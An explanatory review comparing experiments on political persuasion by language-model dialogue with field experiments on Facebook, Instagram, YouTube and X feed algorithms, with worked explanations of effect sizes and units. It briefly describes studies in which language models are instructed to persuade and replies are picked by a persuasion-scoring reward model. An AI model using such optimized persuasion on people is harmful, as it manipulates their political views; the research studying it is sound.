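# Persuasion by language-model dialogue and by recommender algorithms: how the measured effects compare

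## What is being compared, and in what units?

A recommender algorithm is software that selects and orders existing posts, videos or products for each user, usually to raise engagement, such as clicks, comments and time spent. Facebook uses one to fill its feed, and YouTube uses one to choose the next video. A large language model is software that learns from a very large body of writing and composes text in reply to what a person types. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Both technologies have raised fears about political influence, and researchers have run experiments on both, but the recommender experiments and the language-model experiments follow different designs and often report their results in different units.

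Most field experiments that altered people's feeds found little or no change in their political attitudes. One argument for expecting conversational AI to have weak influence too is that changing many minds is hard with any technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that people have overestimated generative AI's effect on elections, partly because mass persuasion is hard and so is reaching the intended audience. Felix Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, likewise expects no significant effect on election results in the near future. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on AI safety, grants that the impact of social-media persuasion is probably overblown, but treats persuasion as something developers could easily train a model to do. How relevant the feed experiments are to conversational AI depends on how similar the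 two technologies are.

### What a recommender does

Companies keep the details of their systems to themselves, but Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe a simplified design that many commercial recommenders share. It has four steps:

1. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules.
2. Candidate generation cuts the remaining pool, which can run to billions of items, down to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit this user.
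3. Ranking gives each candidate a score, which typically reflects a prediction of how the user will respond to it.
4. Re-ranking compares the best items with one another, so that (for example) posts from a single account do not fill the screen.

Most of the personalization happens in the third step. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified scoring formula, which in shortened notation is

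V = L + 3C + 10S + 4D − (6F + 7N + 10B)

L, C and S are the predicted probabilities that the user will like, comment on or share the post, and D is the expected time spent looking at it. The terms in brackets are penalties based on the probabilities that the post comes from a fake account (F), is low-quality news (N) or is clickbait (B). Suppose two posts have equal D and equal penalties. The first has a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share, so its weighted sum is 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.36. The second has 5%, 10% and 4%, so its weighted sum is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.75. The second post ranks higher, although the user is only a quarter as likely to like it.

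Stray and colleagues define engagement as user behaviour that occurs in the normal course of using a platform and that the operator takes as a sign of value to someone. The formula that ranks posts by engagement and quality has no term for what the user will believe after reading a post. An operator could add one, but without it, any effect on opinion is a by-product of that ranking.

Many of the feed experiments compare an algorithmic feed, in which a recommender chooses and orders the posts, with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. X (formerly Twitter) offers both, under the tabs "For you" and "Following". The "For you" tab both reorders posts and adds some from accounts the user does not follow (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). Switching tabs does not change the rest of the platform, such as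 the follow lists and reply buttons. These experiments therefore measure the effect of selecting and ordering posts, which is only part of the effect of social media.

### What a language model does when it argues

In a dialogue persuasion experiment, a participant has a text conversation with a language model that argues for a position. Researchers assign the position in the prompt, the instruction the model receives before the conversation starts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a typical procedure in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with statements of political opinion on a 0–100 scale, exchanged two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a given stance, and then rated the statements again.

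The content of the treatment varies from person to person. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that researchers typically write only a paragraph or so of instructions, and that everything the participant types changes what the model produces next. For comparison, some experiments include a static message, which is a fixed persuasive text that the participant reads without replying.

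Researchers can also vary the model. Personalization means giving it information about the individual, such as age, party or stated reasons for an opinion, so it can tailor its arguments. Post-training is any training after the initial phase that shapes how the model behaves. One method uses a second model, called a reward model, to score candidate replies by how persuasive they are likely to be. Hackenburg and colleagues generated at least twelve candidates at each turn and sent the top-scoring one. They also counted the fact-checkable claims the model made in a conversation and called this number information density.

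The feed experiments on X test a product roughly as people normally use it. The dialogue experiments test a model that has been instructed to persuade, and a chatbot in ordinary use may have no such instructions.

### Belief, attitude, preference, behaviour

"Influence" covers several outcomes. A belief is a view about what is true, such as that the moon landings took place. An attitude is an evaluation, for or against a policy, a party or a person. A preference is what someone wants, or would choose over something else. Behaviour is what someone does. One often does not lead to another. Someone can believe that a carbon tax would cut emissions and still oppose it, or admire a charity for years and never donate to it.

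Preference is the least consistently used of these terms. Brown, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, separates first-order desires, which simply arise, from second-order desires, which a person endorses on reflection. A man scrolling at one in the morning wants the next video but may also wish he didn't. His click records only the first desire, and Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on signals like clicks. Political papers use the word more loosely. A "voting preference" in the dialogue studies can be a rating of one candidate against another, which falls somewhere between an attitude and a plan.

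Most of the experiments measure attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) say the same of the AI persuasion literature in general in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, and warn that effects on attitudes do not always match effects on behaviour. Their own experiments measured behaviour. They counted a petition as signed only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and clicked the button. Experiments on conspiracy theories measure belief. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes closer to measuring preference, because its participants chose a product and were then offered a cash alternative, which gives some idea of how much they wanted the product.

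For feeds, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to rank policy areas by priority and to judge current political events, and collected lists of the accounts that some participants followed. They also measured affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other. Someone who gives their own party 80 degrees on a 0–100 "feeling thermometer" and the other party 20 has a gap of 60.

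None of this directly measures second-order preferences, meaning what a person would, on reflection, want to want. A survey answer given minutes after a conversation is weak evidence of them.

### How an experiment isolates an effect

If heavy users of an algorithmic feed hold more extreme views than light users, the feed may have caused the difference, or people with extreme views may scroll more. Random assignment addresses the second possibility by letting chance alone determine who receives the treatment, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. A control group, which receives no treatment or a neutral one, shows what would have happened anyway.

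What the control group does affects the comparison a good deal. In the petition experiments, the control group chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political topic, so the effect of persuasion is measured against no persuasion. In the experiment on X, people who switched feeds were compared with people who kept their old one, and both feeds may contain plenty of politics.

An intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied with the assignment. Suppose researchers move 1,000 people to a chronological feed. Of these, 800 stay on it and shift by 5 points on an opinion scale, while 200 go back to their old feed and do not shift. The intention-to-treat effect is 4 points, the average over all 1,000. Dividing by the share who complied (4 / 0.8) recovers the 5 points, provided the assignment did not affect the other 200. Researchers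 keep those 200 in the analysis because people who switch back may differ from people who stay, so dropping them would undo the randomization. Noncompliance should dilute effects more in feed experiments, where people have to comply for weeks, than in experiments where the conversation takes place inside a survey.

Persistence is the share of the immediate effect still present at a later survey. If the gap between the groups is 10 points right after a conversation and 4 points a month later, persistence is 40%. The timing of the first measurement differs too. A dialogue study usually asks its questions straight after the conversation, when the effect is likely to be near its peak. Gauthier and colleagues asked theirs after about seven weeks of exposure, so their figures reflect any build-up and fading over that time.

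Participants may also change their answers because they guess what the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. A person who rates a statement, hears ten minutes of argument for it and then sees the same statement again can probably guess which way the researchers expect the rating to move.

### Standardized effects and odds ratios

Studies use different scales, so reviewers often convert a result into units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average:

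standardized effect = (treated mean − control mean) / SD

Suppose the treated group averages 58 on a 0–100 scale, the control group averages 52, and the standard deviation (SD) is 25. The effect is 6 / 25 = 0.24 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average treated person scores higher than about 59% of the control group.

An effect size in SD units depends heavily on the SD used to calculate it. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of a standard handbook for medical reviews, caution that standardizing assumes SDs differ between studies because the scales differ, not because the people do. An experiment that recruits only people who already agree with a claim will tend to have a small SD. With an SD of 12, the same 6-point shift becomes 0.50 SD.

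Some analyses divide the shift by the SD of each person's change from before to after, which can be much smaller than the SD of opinions. If the two ratings have the same SD and a correlation of r, the SD of the change is SD × √(2(1 − r)). With an SD of 25 and r = 0.9, that is about 11, so the same 6-point shift is reported as about 0.54 SD instead of 0.24.

Odds ratios apply to outcomes that either happen or do not, such as voting for a candidate. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 40% of the control group choose candidate A, their odds are 40/60, or about 0.67. If 50% of the treated group do, their odds are 50/50, or 1. The odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's, which is 1 / (40/60) = 1.5.

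An odds ratio of 1.5 that raises the share choosing A from 40% to 50% means the treated group is 25% more likely to choose A, not 50% more likely. Higgins and colleagues describe misreading odds ratios this way as quite common in published work, and it exaggerates the effect most when the event is common. The change in percentage points also depends on the starting share, so the same odds ratio would raise a share of 2% to just under 3%.

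Every estimate also carries uncertainty, which papers usually express as a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If the interval includes zero, the experiment detected no effect, but a wide interval means that a sizable effect is still possible. For example, an estimate of 0.02 SD with an interval from −0.03 to 0.07 rules out anything but a small effect, while the same estimate with an interval from −0.20 to 0.24 is compatible with effects of about 0.2 SD in either direction.

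### Two meanings of "percentage point"

Percentage points properly measure the difference between two shares of people, such as 20% and 25%. Gauthier and colleagues use the term this way for most of their raw comparisons, such as the share of users who follow a conservative account. The dialogue papers often use it for differences in average ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, measure agreement on a 0–100 scale and report the difference between group averages "in units of percentage points (pp)". The petition paper uses "pp" both for attitude effects in earlier work and for the share of people who signed. The ambiguity also appears in news reports, as when Scientific American quoted one of the researchers describing movement on a 0–100 candidate rating as percentage points. "Scale point" is a safer name for one point on such a scale.

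A conversation can raise the average rating of a policy without changing the share of people who support it. Suppose 1,000 people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. Half start at 30 and half at 70. If a conversation moves everyone up by 5 points, to 35 and 75, the average rises by 5 points but the share of supporters stays at 50%.

In a second hypothetical group, 450 people start at 20, 100 at 48 and 450 at 80. Only the 100 in the middle move, from 48 to 52. The average rises by 0.4 scale points, while support rises from 45% to 55%, a gain of 10 percentage points. If the two results are reported as "5 points" and "10 points", the second looks twice as large as the first, although the average change was less than a tenth as large.

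Converting one unit into the other requires knowing or assuming how the answers are distributed. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, raising the average by 5 scale points increases the share of answers above 50 by about 10 percentage points when the average starts at 50, and by about 7 when it starts at 30.

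## What happened when Facebook, Instagram and YouTube changed their recommendations?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics run experiments on both platforms around the 2020 US presidential election. From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers changed what consenting users saw, and they surveyed those users before and after the vote. Three of the experiments altered the feed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed. In a companion paper, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the same lead researchers removed every reshared post. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) lowered the ranking of posts from friends, groups and Pages that shared the user's politics.

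Meta covered the research costs but did not pay the academics, and it agreed not to block any result. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, called the studies rigorous. He also said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

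Each Facebook experiment had about 23,000 participants. The chronological-feed experiment had about 21,000 more on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Only about 1.3% of people who saw the invitation agreed to take part. Those who did were unusually heavy users, with the control group spending 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user. The researchers weighted their main estimates of attitude effects to reflect the wider population of users.

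### Large changes in the feed

The table shows what each change did on Facebook. The figures come from Nyhan and colleagues, Iyer's summary, and the researchers' press release in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*. "Like-minded" sources are those a Facebook classifier placed on the user's side of politics, and "opposing" sources are those it placed on the other side.

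| | Usual feed | Chronological feed | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share from opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Political content | 13.5% | up 15.2% | down nearly 20% | down slightly |
| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | up 68.8% | down 30.6% | down about 28% (repeat offenders only) |
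| Time on Facebook | – | down 21% | down 5% | no detectable change |

On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources from 2.6% of what people saw to about 4.4%, presumably because Facebook's ranking had been limiting their reach. But uncivil posts fell by 43%. The changes were smaller on Instagram, where political content rose by 4.8% and untrustworthy content by 22.1%.

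The chronological feed cut time spent by 21%. The researchers reported time relative to the average user. The control group spent 73% more than average and the chronological group 37% more, and 1.37 / 1.73 is 0.79. Some accounts of the study misreport this as a 73% cut. Dean Eckles, who published his forecasts beside the results in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, had guessed 8%. He suspects a feedback loop in which people with a duller feed log in less, post less, receive fewer likes and so log in even less. Iyer notes that part of the lost time went to TikTok and YouTube, which also use recommenders.

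Nyhan and colleagues made the largest change to the mix of sources, demoting like-minded sources as strongly as they could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty. On a typical day, a person in the control group saw 267 posts, including 143 from like-minded sources, while a person in the treatment group saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources. Posts from opposing sources filled only part of the gap. The share from sources that leaned neither way rose from 25.6% to 35.9%. People in the treatment group also partly offset the change by clicking on, liking or commenting on like-minded posts at a higher rate and engaging with opposing posts at a lower rate.

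### Little change in opinions

None of the three changes had a statistically significant effect on affective polarization. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham puts all three estimates below 0.03 SD, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±0.03 SD. Guess and colleagues also found that the chronological feed did not significantly change political knowledge, self-reported turnout or issue polarization, which is how far apart the two parties' supporters are on policy.

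Removing reshares had one measurable effect outside the platform. It reduced people's knowledge of the news, by 0.07 standard deviations according to Cunningham. The drop was clear among the participants but less certain once the researchers weighted the sample to represent all users. Guess told Princeton SPIA that reshared posts spread some misinformation but carry more material from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Removing them cut more than half of the political news from the feed, reliable and unreliable alike.

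Nyhan and colleagues measured eight main outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. For those seven, the researchers used equivalence tests to rule out effects larger than about ±0.1 SD. These bounds are much wider than Cunningham's interval for affective polarization alone.

The eighth outcome was how consistently people's votes and candidate ratings matched their ideology. People who saw less from their own side were slightly more consistent, by 0.056 SD (with bounds of 0.001 and 0.111), which is the opposite of what the echo-chamber theory predicts. The difference was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The team also tested for effects in particular groups, such as strong ideologues or people with low digital literacy, and none of the 272 subgroup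 estimates was significant after correction.

Another experiment in the same project removed political advertisements for six weeks and also found no detectable effect on polarization, knowledge or turnout (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*).

### What the null results rule out

An effect of 0.03 SD is small. In the US survey series that Cunningham cites, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other rose from about 25 degrees in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, an increase of 1.08 SD on the 1978 spread of answers. One SD is therefore about 23 degrees, and 0.03 SD is about 0.7 degrees. With a point estimate just under 0.03 SD and a margin of 0.03, the true effect could still be nearly 0.06 SD, or 1.4 degrees.

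The experiments answer a narrow question fairly precisely. Changing an established user's Facebook feed for some weeks in late 2020 did not make that person noticeably warmer or colder towards the other party. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, drew the broader conclusion that there was little evidence that social media causes harmful affective polarization. Andrew Lensen, a computer scientist whose comments Scimex collected, objected that the studies show only that changing the algorithm for a few months is unlikely to change attitudes. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side, said much the same in the project's press release and added that they did not know why.

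Nyhan and colleagues offer several explanations. Politics and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, and people also get political information from television, friends and other websites. People's minds are also hard to change during a contentious election. Tucker told Marketplace that the results might have been different if the treatment had lasted two years or taken place in a quieter period.

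For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded sources and did not increase it, and they warn that the two changes may not have equal and opposite effects. If years of a partisan feed have already formed someone's views, removing part of that feed may not undo its influence. The experiment on X could examine this directly, because it switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

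Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who disclosed internal company documents in 2021, made a related complaint to reporters. She argued that by the autumn of 2020, thousands of users had already joined enormous groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023). On this view, the recommender had already influenced which groups people joined, and turning it off did not undo that. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that effects differed by how long someone had been on Facebook, which is weak evidence against this view. But they tested a different treatment, and even the newer users in their study already had a network of friends and groups.

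The experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, whose friends kept their usual feeds and went on posting in response to what they saw there. Munger, a political scientist, argues that an algorithmic feed matches producers with consumers and that both adapt to it. If ranking promotes angry posts, publishers and politicians may write angrier ones. People assigned to a chronological feed would read those posts too, so comparing them with people on the algorithmic feed would not detect this shared effect.

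### Could small effects add up to a large one?

Cunningham's main objection is about scale. He compares the experimental estimates with the rise in affective polarization in the United States, which was about 1.1 SD from 1978 to 2020, an average of about 0.026 SD a year.

He counts the average participant as having had about a month and a half of treatment when surveyed. (Nyhan and colleagues combined surveys from six to eight weeks and from eleven to thirteen weeks into the treatment, so their average is somewhat longer.) In a month and a half, polarization rising at the average national rate would grow by

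0.026 × 1.5 / 12 ≈ 0.003 SD

If recommenders had caused the entire national rise, and changing someone's feed stopped the process for that person, the effect in the experiment would have been 0.003 SD. The margin of error was about ten times as large, so the effect would almost certainly have gone undetected.

Cunningham thinks the experiments understate the total effect for other reasons too. They changed one person's feed but not those of friends and family. He estimates that they altered exposure to political content on Facebook by only about 15%, at a time when the company had already reduced the spread of partisan material. (He describes this change as a reduction, which fits the removal of reshares. But the chronological feed raised political content by about 15%, so it is an odd test of seeing less politics.) He guesses that the aggregate effect of social media is 10 to 20 times what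 such experiments would measure, after accounting for what he calls depth, breadth, duration, timing, category and population. Multiplying 0.03 SD by 10 to 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 SD.

Cunningham's range of 0.3 to 0.6 SD is between about a quarter and just over half of the 1.1 SD growth in polarization, though he concludes that the results are consistent with social media being responsible for all of it. Accounting for all of it would take a multiplier of about 37. His range comes closer to accounting for the growth since social media arrived. He says polarization had been growing for 20 years before then, so if the growth was steady, roughly half of it (0.55 SD) came after social media arrived.

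The multiplier of twenty is also a rough judgement, and it is applied to 0.03 SD, the largest effect compatible with the data. The data are equally compatible with an effect of zero, which would remain zero after multiplication. The argument is still right that the experiments were too small and too short to test whether social media contributed substantially to the national trend, but they provide no evidence that it did.

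Cunningham doubts that it did, on other grounds. Besides the two decades of growth before social media, he points to these:

- Between 1996 and 2012 polarization grew most among the demographic groups least likely to use the internet.
- Social media supplies perhaps a quarter of Americans' exposure to political news, by his estimate, and cable television and talk radio probably have similar shares of the partisan kind.
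- Other countries adopted the same platforms without a consistent rise in polarization.

The media-share estimate is weaker than it looks, because its data stop in 2012 and he knew of nothing more recent. The international comparison seems stronger to me, though a recommender might still have a larger effect in a country with two hostile parties than in one with six.

### Facebook's ranking changed during the experiment

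Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency "break glass" changes to Facebook's feed to slow the spread of voter fraud claims and other inflammatory material. The control group in the chronological experiment used the ordinary Facebook feed, so its feed changed partway through the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Guess and colleagues had not reported this change.

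Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that counts views of news links. From election day, 3 November 2020, until 8 March 2021, the share of those views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than before. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one (the table gives the same gap as a 68.8% increase in the chronological feed). Some of that gap may therefore reflect the emergency measures rather than Facebook's normal ranking.

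Election day fell 40 days into the 91-day experiment. If the 24% drop applied to the control group for the remaining 51 days and did not affect the chronological feed, a rough calculation puts the gap without the drop at about 32%. The normal algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by a smaller margin. Bagchi and colleagues also caution that the two studies define untrustworthy content differently, that their dates overlap only in part, and that a surge of election misinformation may have masked some of the drop.

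Outsiders know little about what the measures did. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the probability, as estimated by software, that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60% likely to break the rules lost 60% of its reach. Meta withdrew a similar measure, aimed at posts with keywords about voter fraud, on 30 November and withdrew this one in early December. Both were therefore in force during the November survey and had been lifted by the time of the December survey.

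Jackson reports that Guess and his co-authors stood by their process and results, and said they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Their reply is partly sound, because random assignment still gives a fair comparison between a chronological feed and Facebook as it was that autumn. But the experiment, including its null result on polarization, does not show how a chronological feed compares with Facebook in an ordinary month. The criticism applies less to the other two experiments, because both groups in each kept Facebook's ranking and the emergency measures should have reached both.

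### YouTube

A slightly different worry about YouTube's recommender is that it creates a "rabbit hole", in which each suggested video is more extreme than the last. Two research teams studied this without changing YouTube.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu and colleagues built a YouTube-like video site with real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they made the recommendations either ideologically balanced or slanted, then measured participants' attitudes to policy. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on those attitudes.

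This design has an advantage over the Facebook experiments because the researchers controlled the recommendations themselves and could push people towards one-sided material as well as away from it. It could detect a sizable change in opinion after a short period of viewing, but not the effect of months of recommendations. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that no academic experiment of practical size could detect very small effects.

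Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, asked how much of people's partisan viewing comes from the algorithm rather than their own choices. They used programs called bots that watch videos automatically. Some replayed the viewing histories of real users. Others started with the same kind of history and then followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, which showed what a person would have watched if they had left every choice to the algorithm.

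On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real users had chosen, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, its sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, while its homepage recommendations changed more slowly.

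The bot study can detect which way the recommender steers a viewer with a given history, at least on YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change. It cannot measure persuasion, because bots have no opinions to change, or show where the real users' tastes came from. Someone who now seeks out partisan channels may have found the first one through a recommendation years earlier, but that person's viewing would count as free choice in the study.

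## Which feed experiments did shift opinions, and did the shifts last?

The Meta experiments removed or weakened the algorithmic feed for people who already had one. Gauthier and colleagues did this on X and also tested the reverse. In 2023 they paid some users who had kept the algorithm off to turn it on, and those users' political opinions shifted. Other researchers have since slightly changed how people feel about the opposing party by reordering posts based on their content.

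### Switching X's algorithm on

The polling company YouGov recruited American adults who said they used X at least several times a month. At the start of the study, 76% were on the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% were on the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and take a second survey about seven weeks later. In all, 4,965 people completed both surveys, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, because any user could change the setting.

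This created two experiments. The first compares the people who stayed on the chronological feed with those who switched the algorithm on, among the 1,206 who began on the chronological feed. The second compares those who kept the algorithm on with those who switched it off, among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed. The table shows the raw results at the end of the experiments. The first row is an average score for how closely people's priorities matched issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows are shares of people.

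| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative on all three political measures. The largest gap was 7.4 percentage points, in views of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 13.0). The gap on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump was 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2). These intervals are wide, and with many questions some differences will arise by chance, so the researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm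 on moved that index 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative views (0.04 to 0.21).

Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.017 SD, also in a conservative direction (p = 0.45), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching it off simply reversed the effect of switching it on, the estimate should have been near −0.12, well outside that interval. The second experiment had three times as many participants as the first, so a small sample does not explain why it detected no effect.

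People on X whose algorithm was switched on became more critical of the Trump investigations, but switching it on or off had no detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are harder to change in a short period than opinions about current events. This may explain part of the contrast with the Meta experiments, which concentrated on polarization. It cannot explain all of it, because switching the algorithm off on X did not change opinions about current events either.

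The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The researchers treat this difference as suggestive because the sample was too small to test subgroups reliably. If the difference is real, the feed mostly moved people already receptive to conservative messages further in that direction.

The table's two middle columns show that, after seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along (40.9% and 41.0% on Zelensky, for example). The algorithm may have most of its effect within weeks, and long-standing users may already have been affected. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so their answers may be similar for different reasons.

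### How followed accounts could keep the effect going

Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. The average post had 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed had fewer posts from news organisations (11.3% instead of 26.7%) and more from political activists (27.3% instead of 21.5%). Its political tilt was modest, with conservative posts rising from 14.6% to 17.1% and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%.

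Gauthier and colleagues propose that such a feed has lasting effects through the accounts people follow:

1. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, and it gives conservative activists more room (11.0% of posts instead of 8.4%).
2. Some users start following those accounts. Switching the algorithm on raised the following of conservative activists by 0.18 SD (0.05 to 0.32), with no significant change for liberal accounts or news outlets.
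3. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 9.0 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed chronological (2.6 to 15.5).
4. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore goes on seeing accounts that the algorithm introduced. People who switched it off in the experiment did not significantly change whom they followed.

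This could explain why switching off an algorithm has no detectable effect. Most people in such an experiment have used the algorithm for years, so it has already influenced both groups, and comparing them doesn't reveal that influence. Frances Haugen made the same complaint about Facebook groups, and the third step above is direct experimental evidence that something like this happens on X. The mechanism may be weaker on Facebook because its feed relies more on friends, whom people mostly know from elsewhere.

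The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed. A gap of 3.7 percentage points in a group of that size comes to about ten people. The order of events is also uncertain, since people may follow conservative accounts because their views have already become more conservative. The algorithm also raised liberal activists' share of posts from 12.9% to 16.1%, but this did not lead people to follow more of them, so greater visibility cannot be the only reason people followed the conservative ones.

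Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who were on the chronological feed at the start had actively chosen to leave the default. They were slightly older, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. But reweighting cannot adjust for unmeasured traits. Gauthier and colleagues mention autonomy and a desire for control, either of which could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one. The claim that the algorithm's effects are hard to reverse depends on comparing the two experiments, and because users were randomly assigned only within each experiment, differences between the groups could bias that comparison.

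The size and direction of the effect are also specific to X in the summer of 2023, under one owner and one version of the software. A recommender that promoted both sides equally might move people in both directions and have an average effect of zero.

### Reordering posts by what they contain

Switching between feeds changes many things at once, including the number of news stories, activists and jokes. Two later trials targeted particular kinds of post. In both, participants installed a browser extension that rearranged the platform's feed before it appeared on screen, so the trials again didn't need the company's permission.

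*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X during the US election campaign in July and August 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of what participants saw before the intervention.

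The trial consisted of two parallel experiments and lasted ten days, with feeds unchanged for the first three. One experiment, with 727 people, moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. The other, with 529 people, added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The day after the trial, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

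In a study published in *Science* in 2025, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (−4.79 to −0.17).

Each interval comes close to including zero, but the result is more convincing because two separate experiments moved people in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Participants also seem unlikely to have been guessing what the researchers wanted, since 74% reported no noticeable effect on their experience of X. But removing nearly all the hostile posts had only about as large an effect as adding a quarter more of them, which is a much smaller change to the feed. Adding a hostile post may do more harm than removing one does good, or the estimates may be too rough to tell. The researchers were also more likely to find an effect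 because they recruited only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political and asked them to use X daily.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer trial. It covered Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 people. The control group kept the platforms' usual ranking, and everyone else received one of five alternatives:

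- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that upset expectations, such as a liberal taking a conservative position.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would value.
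- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible news sources of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD, which was significant at the 5% level and implies an interval from just above zero to about 0.05 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. The index also includes a question about being friends with people from the other party, so the two figures are not the same result in different units. All five estimates were reductions, but only two were individually significant: Add News (0.044 SD) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (0.042 SD).

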